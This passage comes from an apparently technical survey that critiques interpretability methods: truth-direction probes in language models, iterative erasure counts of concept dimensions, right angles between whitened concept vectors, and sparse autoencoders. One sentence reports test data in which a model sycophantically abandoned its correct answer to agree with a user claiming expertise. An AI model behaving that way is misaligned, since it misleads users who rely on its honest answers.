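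The relative strength of the two directions also changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes for affirmative city statements were nearly perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked almost all negated statements the wrong way round. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. The two-dimensional account may therefore describe one stage of the model's processing.

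### How far does one direction reach?

More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, the bar for success was low, since it included any AUC above 0.5, which is chance level.

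In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", though somewhat less well for "or" on three topics. This doesn't show that the model computed the truth of the combined statement. If its activations only encoded how many of the two parts were true, a count of 2 would mark the true "and" statements, and a count of 1 or 2 would mark the true "or" statements. AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold lies, so this count would score perfectly on both.

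Probes transfer less well to statements that take several steps to judge. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes trained on these statements reached an AUC of 0.82, but probes trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city statements. Likewise, probes trained on one-step sums transferred well to simple facts but poorly to sums with two or three operations.

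A short instruction also changes the results, which an analyst who used only one prompt would miss. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without it. Yet with such instructions, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred to simple facts much better, with an average AUC of 0.96.

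*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others, but they failed on sycophantic lies (AUC about 0.55), where the model had abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In another test, the model was asked to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they went against the request. A probe trained on these labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on the original five types. Reversing its predictions would give 0.72, as one would expect if the direction partly tracked literal truth.

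Ying and colleagues concluded that a general truth direction exists because a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because one probe can work on several datasets even if each has a different truth direction. For example, if true and false statements differ by (1, 0) in one dataset and by (0, 1) in another, the two differences are orthogonal, yet true statements score higher along (1, 1) in both. The same is possible for ten datasets in thousands of dimensions, as long as no dataset's difference is a linear combination of the others'. The probe's success is not guaranteed, since noise can still reduce its accuracy, but a better test would leave one dataset out of training and try the probe on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, came closer to that test. They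 trained probes on more than 40 datasets, and these transferred to new tasks much better than probes trained on one.

Ying and colleagues also found that a similarity measure between two probes predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98. The measure weights the probes' directions by the covariance of the test activations, so it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe is nearly perfect on those statements, another that correlates strongly with it will usually do well too. The paper's simulations with artificial data gave an R² of at least 0.95 in every condition, so most of this fit comes from the method, although the differences in transfer between datasets do not.

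### A single axis and a full probe

Vicidomini asked how much of a model's information about truth lies along one axis. To find that axis, Vicidomini took pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" and computed the main direction of the differences between the model's activations on them. Vicidomini then compared this axis with a logistic probe on the full activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

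| Statements | Single axis, AUC | Full probe, AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs of more obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from two mixed sources | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of the obscure facts. Vicidomini infers that truth takes up more dimensions when a model knows less, and also when the material is more varied. But knowledge has only a small effect on the gap here, and a linear probe also uses only one direction, so its score of 0.841 on the mixed statements shows that a better single direction existed. The gap measures how far the direction of greatest difference falls short of the best classifier, which need not indicate how many dimensions truth occupies.

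Removing the full stop from the end of each sentence changed the result. Vicidomini read activations at the last token, which was a full stop in both sentences of a pair. Without it, the last token came from the word that made the statement true or false, such as "star" or "planet". The average gap across six models then fell from 0.094 to 0.016, and truth looked almost one-dimensional. Vicidomini attributes this to the axis detecting the word itself. Without the full stop, the axis scored slightly above chance even on the embeddings, before any layer had processed the sentence, with an average AUC of 0.534.

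### How a truth direction could arise

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, used a one-layer transformer to show one way that learning to predict text could lead a model to represent truth. In its training text, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. A model that could tell whether a statement it had just read was true could therefore predict later statements better.

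The network first memorised individual facts in only a few training steps. Much later, it learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, and its predictions improved. The experiment makes a truth direction in large models more plausible, and the team found supporting patterns in pretrained models. It also suggests a rival explanation, that the direction may track whether the surrounding text is reliable, since knowing this helps prediction in this setting. In ordinary documents, reliability correlates with many things besides truth, such as a careful tone.

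### What else could transfer?

A probe could transfer from one dataset to another by detecting a style they share. Ying and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write most of their true and false statements, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced subtle biases. For example, the false statements in every domain might sound slightly more contrived. Fitting Garg's wording test on some of these domains and applying it to others would help to rule out this explanation.

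Another possibility is that the direction represents agreement rather than truth. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that change a model's answer from "No" to "Yes" when added on false statements, and from "Yes" to "No" when ablated on true ones. They found several that did so almost every time in the larger models. But a direction that just makes the model say "Yes" would pass both tests. Asking the model whether a statement is false would distinguish truth from agreement, because "No" would then be the right answer for true statements.

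Truth is harder to separate from common opinion. Most people who know about Paris or Spanish vocabulary would give the same labels as the researchers, so a feature for "what people would say" would transfer about as well as one for truth. Roger also cautioned that the direction CCS finds may not correspond to the model's beliefs. TruthfulQA, which Cho and colleagues used, includes questions whose popular answers are false. But a probe trained on those questions can learn the difference between true and popular answers from the labels, so it is more informative to fit a direction on uncontroversial facts and test whether it still picks the correct answer over the popular one.

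## Does the number of directions found measure a concept's dimension?

To check whether a network has more than one truth direction, researchers can remove the first one they find, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe fails. The number of rounds also depends on the probe, the amount of data and the coordinates, so it isn't a reliable count of the dimensions the network uses for the concept. It can be large even when the concept is a single variable.

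### Erasing one direction at a time

The best-known version of this procedure is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* introduced to remove information such as gender. Each round trains a linear classifier, takes its weights as a direction, and removes that direction from all the data. Successive directions must be perpendicular, because the data no longer vary along a removed direction and using it would not improve a classifier.

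A linear classifier could at first distinguish the embeddings of masculine-associated words from those of feminine ones perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3%. *Null It Out* described the gender subspace as spanning "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* repeated the experiment with a single projection along the difference in means, which did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. INLP needs more rounds because its classifier, a support vector machine, sets its boundary mainly by the points closest to the other class, so removing the resulting direction can leave most of the two classes well apart.

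The gap was larger in BERT. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed information about each word's grammatical relation, which had 41 possible labels. INLP made 779 projections and the difference-in-means method made 41. Each activation in the standard BERT has only 768 numbers, so 779 directions can't all be independent. Removing so many directions also does damage unrelated to grammar. INLP cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 9%, but removing 779 random directions cut it to 5%. Removing 41 directions with the difference-in-means method cut accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94%.

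### Twenty copies of one variable

Roger applied the same idea to CCS, crediting it to Nora Belrose. In recursive CCS, each new probe must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, so at least 20 perpendicular directions distinguished true from false about as well as the first. Yet ablating just one direction, the difference in means, had reduced probes on the same activations to chance accuracy.

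Alex Mennen, commenting on Roger's post, gave an example in which both things happen. Suppose each of n coordinates contains the same variable X plus a tiny amount of its own noise. For instance, suppose there are 20 coordinates, X is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each coordinate alone classifies almost every statement correctly, and the 20 coordinate directions are perpendicular. But as with Roger's identical coordinates, one ablation along the difference-in-means direction, (1, 1, …, 1), removes X from all 20 and leaves only noise.

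These data contain one variable, but a probe that copies one coordinate at a time needs 20 rounds to remove it. A least-squares probe would weight all 20 coordinates equally, so removing its direction would end the procedure after one round.

Roger thought the 20 directions would make it hard to find the one that represents the model's beliefs, since deciding which of them to include takes at least 20 yes-or-no choices. Collin Burns replied that the important number was how many directions were functionally different. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many different boundaries will separate them. The surprisingly high accuracy of Roger's untrained directions supports this explanation. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) reports a similar result for steering vectors.

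Comparing the probes' mistakes would be more informative than counting the probes. If the probes read copies of one variable, they should misclassify the same statements. If 20 probes were instead each 91% accurate with independent, normally distributed noise, each would place the class means 1.34 standard deviations from its boundary. Averaging all 20 would raise this distance to 1.34 × √20 ≈ 6 standard deviations, so the combined probe would almost never be wrong.

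### How a shear adds a direction

The count can change even if the probe stays the same. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two independent standard normal variables, S and N. The label is positive when S is above zero, regardless of N. The activation is (S + aN, N), where a is a fixed number.

If a = 0, the activation is (S, N), and a least-squares probe puts all its weight on the first coordinate. Ablating that direction leaves (0, N), which has no relation to the label, so the count is one.

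If a = 1, the activation is (S + N, N). The probe can still recover S exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1). Ablating that direction gives

(S + N, N) − (S/2)(1, −1) = (N + S/2, N + S/2).

Both coordinates still contain S, and a second probe can classify about 65% of examples correctly. Removing its direction too leaves nothing for a third probe to use, so the count is two directions.

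The change from (S, N) to (S + aN, N) is a shear, which slides each point sideways in proportion to its second coordinate. It loses no information, because subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first reverses it. With or without the shear, one weighted sum of the coordinates gives S, and one ablation can erase the label by setting the first coordinate to zero, which leaves (0, N). This ablation is along the difference in means, since N averages zero in both classes. The probe's direction is different after the shear because it has to cancel N to recover S.

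Jin and colleagues prove that the count is two for every a other than zero, even if the probe has a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. But the second direction is always weak. Without the penalty, it explains (2/π)a²/(a² + (1 + a²)²) of the label's variance, a share that peaks at 13% when a = 1. Unlike Mennen's example, this one therefore can't account for 20 truth probes of similar accuracy.

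The number of directions found can overstate a concept's dimension by more when the activations have more coordinates. In another test, the activations had eight coordinates and the target consisted of two numbers. Removing one direction at a time took two rounds when the original coordinates were only rotated. It took eight rounds in all 200 random mixings that stretched some directions at least three times as much as others.

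A trained network could contain either version of the activations. Cain (2026) points out in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that if a linear layer reads the activations, changing its weights to undo the shear leaves the network's output unchanged. Cain made such changes to two small image classifiers, and every prediction stayed the same. Transformers have less of this freedom because many components read the same residual stream, usually after a normalisation step that a shear would disturb.

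### Twenty runs with a known answer

The theorem concerns ideal probes with unlimited data. To test trained probes, Jin and colleagues hid an angle in artificial data. S was now the sine and cosine of a random angle, and N was a pair of noise values. The activation was again (S + aN, N), so it had four coordinates. They copied the probe settings and stopping rule from a study of video models, and ran the procedure 20 times for each value of a, with 4,000 examples per run.

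When a was 0 or 0.25, every run stopped after one successful round. At each of the five larger values tested, from 0.5 to 2, every run passed at least two rounds. When a was 1, the runs averaged 5.75 successful rounds, and two reached the limit of eight.

Each probe had two outputs and removed two directions. Doubling the count, as the video study does, would give 11.5 dimensions for data with only four coordinates. The result can exceed four because a new probe's weights can point partly along directions that earlier rounds removed. Ablating such a direction tilts the remaining data without reducing the number of dimensions they occupy, so a later probe can succeed again.

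Too little data also added rounds. With 500 examples, 9 of the 20 runs went past one round even without a shear.

### What "dimension" can mean

Jin and colleagues distinguish several quantities that researchers might call a concept's dimension. The table gives the value of each for the two examples when a = 1.

| Quantity | What it measures | Sign of S | Hidden angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Hidden variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
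| Sufficient linear dimension | Fewest weighted sums of the activation that keep all its information about the label | 1 | 2 |
| Cross-covariance rank | Independent directions in which the activation varies linearly with the label | 1 | 2 |
| Minimum erasing rank | Fewest dimensions an edit must remove to erase the label | 1 | 2 |
| Iterative erasure count | Successful rounds before a probe fails | 2 | 3 to 8 |
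| Cumulative edit rank | Dimensions that all the rounds together have altered | 2 | 4 |

The cross-covariance rank depends on how the researcher codes the label. An angle coded in degrees is a single number, so the rank can't exceed one, while coding it as a sine and cosine allows a rank of two. The rank also doesn't capture any relationship that leaves the class averages equal, such as when the label depends only on a coordinate's distance from zero.

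The erasure count doesn't reliably match the number of features in a model either. It would be too low for the earlier network with two truth features, each with its own independent noise. The best linear probe for that network points along the difference in means, so iterative erasure would stop after one round. The count is too high for the sheared data, which have one relevant variable but a count of two.

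### When the count stays the same

Ablating a direction means moving each activation until the probe's reading is zero, which can be done along many different lines. Ordinary ablation takes the shortest path, which runs along the probe's weights. But a shear changes distances, so it also changes which path is shortest.

In the original coordinates, ablation takes (S, N) to (0, N). Applying the shear with a = 1 to both points gives (S + N, N) and (N, N). The equivalent edit after the shear therefore subtracts S from the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. It still erases the label in one round.

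Jin and colleagues prove that the sequence of rounds stays the same if the metric, the probe and its penalty all change along with the coordinates. The metric is the rule for measuring distances and angles, and it determines the path. The probe has to find the equivalent weights in the new coordinates, which an ordinary ridge penalty can prevent. For example, the shear turns the weights (1, 0) into (1, −1), which raises their squared length from 1 to 2 and doubles the penalty on the same classifier. If only the penalty is corrected, the count in the sheared example is still two. Rotations don't require correcting the metric or the penalty, because they preserve distances and angles.

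The covariance of the data provides a metric that adjusts automatically when the coordinates change. Using this metric is equivalent to whitening the activations first, as *LEACE* does. But for a two-class label and a least-squares probe without a penalty, the first round then always removes the difference in means. The count is therefore one for any such label that a probe can read, in any network, so it is stable but doesn't distinguish compact representations from spread-out ones.

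The choice of coordinates also affects erasure in real activations. Jin and colleagues took V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, and trained probes to detect whether a hand in an image was touching something. They repeated this after transforming the activations with five invertible maps that stretched some directions ten times as much as others. Before erasure, the probes had an AUC of 0.822 on both the original and transformed activations. After ten rounds of erasure, new probes averaged 0.665 on the original activations and 0.776 on the transformed ones. The AUC was higher on the transformed activations in all 25 comparisons.

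Jin and colleagues accept the argument that a trained model has only one set of coordinates and that these are the ones to study, as long as the researcher declares the choice. Even then, finding more directions in one layer than in another needn't mean that the concept takes up more dimensions there, because layers can differ in how unevenly they stretch the same information.

### Physical variables in a video model

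They copied their procedure from *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026), which examined V-JEPA 2 and a second video model, partly with simulated videos of a rolling ball. Joseph and colleagues reported about 20 directions for whether an event is physically possible and 40 to 50 for the ball's heading, rising to as many as 80 near the output. They took this as evidence that the models represent motion in a distributed way, unlike a physics engine, which uses a few compact variables.

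The paper's counts for heading vary a good deal. For layer 8 of V-JEPA 2's Large version, an appendix lists 136 dimensions, but the steering experiment met its stopping rule after 25 probes, or 50 dimensions. The same appendix lists 400 dimensions for each of the last four layers. The stopping rule is one likely reason for the variation, because the R² threshold for heading is 0.3 in the summary of the counts and 0.1 in the appendix on the method.

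The sample was also small, with 392 videos of constant motion and 1,024 numbers per activation. Jin and colleagues simulated activations of that length in which only the first number determined a two-class label. They estimated the difference in means from 100 examples and ablated it, but a probe then trained on new data still had an AUC of 0.881. When they used 8,000 examples for the estimate, the AUC fell to 0.572. Removing the true direction lowered the AUC to 0.499.

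One hundred examples are too few to estimate the direction accurately. The true gap between the class means is about 1.6, all in the first coordinate. With 50 examples per class, each of the other 1,023 coordinates adds a random error of about 0.2, and together these errors have a length of about 0.2 × √1,023 ≈ 6.4. The estimated direction is therefore mostly noise, and removing it leaves most of the information about the label in place. Real activations vary much less evenly than these simulated ones, so the numbers above wouldn't apply to the video model, but the same problem could still have inflated the counts of directions found there.

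Several of Joseph and colleagues' other findings don't depend on the number of directions found. Heading first becomes easy to read about a third of the way through the network. When they blocked attention between nearby parts of the video in those layers, the R² for heading fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying ordinary images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. Many individual units in those layers also respond most strongly to one heading, with the preferred headings covering the full circle, and this is a finding about the model's own coordinates.

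The steering evidence still supports a narrower conclusion. The team edited layer 8 activations so that a set of probes would all read a heading of 90°. They then tested the edit with a separate probe, trained on videos that weren't used to build the edit. That probe's readings were on average 82.9° from the target before steering and 11.9° after steering with 20 probes. With one to five probes, the error stayed above 50°. So the edit's effect was not limited to the probes that defined it. The paper also reports errors below 0.5° when steering with all the probes, but if those same probes measured the error, it is near zero because the procedure solves for that.

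Needing 20 probes doesn't show that heading occupies 20 or 40 dimensions. In Mennen's example, suppose a new probe averages the 20 coordinates, which all start at −1. Changing one coordinate to 1 raises the average only to −0.9, so steering one coordinate at a time would reverse the probe's answer only after more than half had changed. A single shift along (1, 1, …, 1) would be enough. The corresponding test for heading would be to steer within the two directions given by the covariance of the activations with the sine and cosine of heading.

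The experiment also measured only a probe's output on the edited activations. V-JEPA 2 has a second component that predicts the representations of hidden or future parts of a video. Feeding the edited activations to this component would show whether the predicted motion changes too.

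## Do right angles between concepts reveal how a model organises them?

Whitening changes both the number of erasure rounds and the angles between directions. After whitening, two directions may be perpendicular because of how the network relates the two concepts, or because whitening makes most directions nearly perpendicular. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) took such right angles as evidence that language models represent the hierarchy from "animal" down to "mammal" geometrically.

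### What the theory predicts

At its last step, a language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Each token has a vector, called its unembedding, and its score is the product of this vector with the final activation. A higher score makes the token more likely. Park and colleagues studied the unembeddings of Gemma-2B, an open Google model with about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers per vector, and repeated the work on LLaMA-3-8B. They subtracted the average unembedding and whitened the result.

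In the theory, adding a vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "cat". Adding a vector v changes the log odds between two tokens by v's dot product with the difference between their unembeddings. So v must have the same dot product with the unembedding of every animal word. Its dot products with the unembeddings of all other words must also equal one another, and a suitable choice of origin makes them zero.

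Subtracting the "animal" vector from the "mammal" vector gives a vector that separates mammals from other animals. Adding the "animal" vector shouldn't affect that contrast, so the two vectors should be perpendicular. By the same reasoning, the "animal" vector should be perpendicular to "bird" minus "mammal". A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} should form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with a corner for each member.

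Park and colleagues prove that these right angles follow if such vectors exist and if the inner product (the rule for measuring angles) makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. They estimate that inner product by whitening. The theorem doesn't imply that such vectors exist whenever the right angles appear.

To test the prediction, the researchers used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For each concept, they collected all the words below it and computed a vector similar to the words' average, but adjusted to favour directions along which those words vary little. They then measured the cosine between each parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector. The cosines were close to 0, which means the two were nearly at right angles.

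### The same pictures from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on concepts that should not form a hierarchy. One set contained emotions, including opposites such as joy and sadness. Another contained nonsense categories, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". They also replaced Gemma's unembeddings with an untrained random matrix.

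The plots looked much the same each time. Joy words spread around zero on the sadness axis, though Golechha and colleagues had expected negative values. The nonsense categories formed polytopes, and so did animal categories with random unembeddings. Golechha and colleagues attribute this to whitening in a high-dimensional space, which makes almost all vectors nearly orthogonal.

### Six tokens and an invented class

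Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Invent a class {a, b, c} and represent it by the average of its tokens, (a + b + c)/3. The difference between member a and the class is

a − (a + b + c)/3 = (2a − b − c)/3.

The dot product of this difference and the class vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0, so the two are perpendicular even though the class means nothing. This result depends on the class vector being an average. If it were the sum a + b + c, the difference would be −b − c and the dot product would be −2.

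The same holds for any class of N such tokens and any subset of it. The class average has an inner product of 1/N with both the subset's average and itself, so it is at right angles to the difference between the two averages.

Whitening can make vectors perpendicular even if they start out far from it. For example, suppose four tokens have the vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first two have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 and the second of 1, so whitening divides the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The first two vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

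If a vocabulary has no more tokens than dimensions, whitening makes all the tokens equally long and equally far apart, unless there is a coincidence such as three tokens lying on one line. With six tokens, subtracting the mean leaves each pair with a cosine of −0.2, so they are not exactly perpendicular. But the relation between class and member still holds exactly, because every pair has the same dot product.

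### Angles in 2,048 dimensions

Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular to one another. They can still be nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in many dimensions usually are. If we choose coordinates so that the first of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine therefore averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For n = 2,048 this is about 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5° of a right angle.

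Whitening forces a trained network's tokens to match this figure on average. It gives the tokens a variance of 1 in every direction, so their mean squared dot product with any fixed vector equals that vector's squared length. In n dimensions, the tokens' own mean squared length is n. If all the tokens are equally long, the typical dot product between two of them is therefore √n, and dividing by the product of their lengths, n, gives a typical cosine of 1/√n, whatever the network has learned. Training can only affect which pairs are closer together than average and which are further apart.

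An angle near 90° needs a baseline before anyone interprets it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) provides one from random subspaces in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, where the mean angle was 88.7°. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the whitened inner product on the grounds that independent concepts tend to be roughly orthogonal under it, but directions derived from two lists of random words usually would be too.

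The same arithmetic explains why nonsense categories look clearly separated from other tokens. Suppose each token has a random vector of squared length 2,048, and a class vector is the average of 100 of them. The class vector then has a squared length of about 20.5. Measured along the class vector, with the class vector itself at 1, the 100 members cluster around 1 and all other tokens around 0, both with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The groups barely overlap because each member contributed to the class vector they are measured against.

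### Why any few categories form a polytope

Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. A simplex generalises these shapes to any number of corners, and a few vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost always form one. The vectors for "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile" would form a simplex even if the model had assigned them at random.

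We should also expect other concepts to lie outside the shape. A triangle in a room is flat, so a random point in the room has no chance of lying exactly on it. Similarly, a polytope with k corners occupies at most k − 1 dimensions, so it has no volume in 2,048 dimensions unless it has at least 2,049 corners.

Even 2,049 random corners would almost never enclose the centre of the space. The vectors from the centre to these corners satisfy one linear relation, and the centre lies inside only if all the coefficients have the same sign. If each vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, the probability is 2 in 2^2,049, or 2^−2,048.

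Park and colleagues made the stronger prediction that the words in each category would concentrate at its corner. The random classes of 100 words show that testing this prediction also needs a baseline. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier post about the replication, also got simplices from random tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This difference could be informative, because averaging unrelated vectors mostly cancels them out, while averaging the vectors of words that share a component preserves it.

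### Do the added controls answer the objection?

Kiho Park replied to that post, agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and pointed to a new version of the paper with several. Park also corrected the claim about emotions. The plot had axes for sadness and for all emotions together, but no vector for joy. When Park estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the same word lists, their cosine was 0.22, ten times the random spread. So joy and sadness are not perpendicular in Gemma, and the positive sign suggests they have something in common, perhaps that both are emotions.

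One of the new controls replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine was then far from 0, which Park took to show that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the right angles. However, this result also follows from algebra. If a child vector c and a random parent r are perpendicular and equally long, the dot product of c − r with r is minus the squared length of r, so the cosine between them is −1/√2, or about −0.71. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, noting that the contrast is largely due to the random vector's nonzero length.

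Another control shuffled the unembeddings, so that each word received some other word's vector. "Mammal" was still a subset of "animal", but the vectors were no longer related to the words' meanings. The right angles remained, as expected from the six-token example. Park and colleagues acknowledge this result and derive it in an appendix.

They therefore estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that a child's words were no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 for Gemma but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled version, which they call "highly nontrivial" in so many dimensions.

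The −0.2 also follows from the arithmetic. Suppose the tokens are perpendicular with length 1, and the parent vector is the average of 0.7N of the parent's N words. Its squared length is then 1/(0.7N), or about 1.43/N. Its dot product with the child vector still averages 1/N, because the two samples share fewer words. The dot product of the parent vector with the child-minus-parent difference is therefore about −0.43/N instead of 0. If the parent has two or three times as many words as the child, the cosine is between −0.24 and −0.19.

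| Unembeddings | Words used | Measured cosine | Cosine if all tokens were perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | All | Near 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, random parent | All | Far from 0 | About −0.7 |
| Shuffled | All | Near 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled | Separate 70% samples | About −0.2 | −0.24 to −0.19 |
| Gemma | Separate 70% samples | Near 0 | −0.24 to −0.19 |

Only the bottom row departs from the baseline, so this control answers part of the objection. That row probably differs because Gemma's animal words share a component. Two samples of them then have nearly the same average, and the sampling error that produces the −0.2 becomes relatively small.

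This is evidence that Gemma groups words by meaning, but weaker evidence that it encodes the hierarchy in right angles. A random half of the animal words would also tend to pass the test. The average vector of such a half differs from the average of all animal words only by chance, and the inner product of this difference with the "animal" vector averages exactly zero across all possible halves. Distinguishing "mammal" from an arbitrary subset of animals therefore requires a different test.

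When Park and colleagues centred the unembeddings without whitening them, the right angles disappeared. They regard this as support for the whitened inner product, but it would also be expected if whitening creates the right angles. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives better support for whitening, because SAEs trained on unembeddings found meaningful latents only after whitening. This shows that whitened coordinates are useful for finding structure, but it does not make right angles in them surprising.

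### An intervention with the same baseline

Park and colleagues also added concept vectors to the final activation. A vector of length 1 from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log odds between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. Their theory requires this selective effect.

However, the change in log odds equals the dot product of the added vector and the difference between two unembeddings. It doesn't depend on the input, so the experiment measures the same geometry again. The team had also estimated the vectors from all the words, including those in the test.

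Nonsense classes would give a similar result. The averages of two classes of 100 random tokens differ by a vector of length √(20.5 + 20.5) ≈ 6.4. Adding a vector of length 1 in that direction would raise the log odds of one class over the other by 6.4 on average. The log odds between tokens within a class would change by a mean of about 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Park and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.2 for mammals and reptiles. A stricter test would estimate the vectors from some words and measure the effect on others.

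### Evidence beyond the baseline

Some of the paper's other results pass this kind of test. Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and measured the held-out 30% along it. On a scale where the concept vector is at 1, the held-out words were close to 1 and random words were close to 0. With shuffled unembeddings, the held-out words were also close to 0. Chance can't explain this, but the word lists included plurals and capitalised forms, so some of the success may come from having "dog" in one group and "dogs" in the other.

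The best evidence of hierarchy in these unembeddings is the similarity between sibling concepts, rather than any right angle. "Mammal" and "bird" have substantially similar vectors in Gemma, as expected if both contain an "animal" component, but siblings become nearly perpendicular after shuffling. Similarity between parent and child is weaker evidence because it remains after shuffling. Even if all token vectors were perpendicular, a child with half of its parent's words would have a cosine of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the parent.

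This hierarchy may come from word statistics rather than from anything the model does with it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, built artificial embeddings using only the rule that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. Parent vectors were again nearly perpendicular to child-minus-parent vectors. So even if right angles reflect real structure in the unembeddings, they don't necessarily show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchy.

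Nava and Wyart then tested a more specific prediction of their theory, that the directions along which a group of related words varies most should separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They sampled WordNet trees of 15 words and measured how well the k leading patterns of variation in Gemma's unembeddings overlapped with the predicted ones. Random sets of k patterns would overlap by k/15 on average.

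Gemma's overlap was well above the level found after shuffling vectors across the whole vocabulary, and it was also higher than when the same 15 vectors were shuffled among their positions in the tree. The second shuffle preserves every angle between the vectors and changes only which word each belongs to, so neither whitening nor high dimensionality can explain the difference. The overlap also exceeded both baselines in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, though by much less. The theory of Park and colleagues covers only the final layer.

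## Do sparse autoencoders find what the network has learned?

The concept vectors in the previous section came from lists of words that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need such lists, because it builds its own dictionary from the activations. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how accurately it rebuilds the activations and how well a language model can describe its latents. Both scores can be almost as high for a network with random weights as for a trained one, and the description score can stay high when part of the SAE is random.

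### The training objective

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, give the standard design. An encoder decides how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder holds the dictionary. For an activation x, the encoder computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E).

Each row of W_E is the direction along which one latent reads the activation, and b_E sets the thresholds. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

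x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

where the columns of W_D are the dictionary vectors and b_D is a constant offset. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The term ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the latents' strengths, and λ sets how much that sum adds to the loss. For example, rebuilding (4, 5) as 1 × (1, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves no error and uses a total strength of 6, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.6. Using only (0.6, 0.8) at strength 6.4 gives a higher loss of 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. In practice, training also fixes the length of the dictionary vectors. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the sparsity term without changing the reconstruction, by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller.

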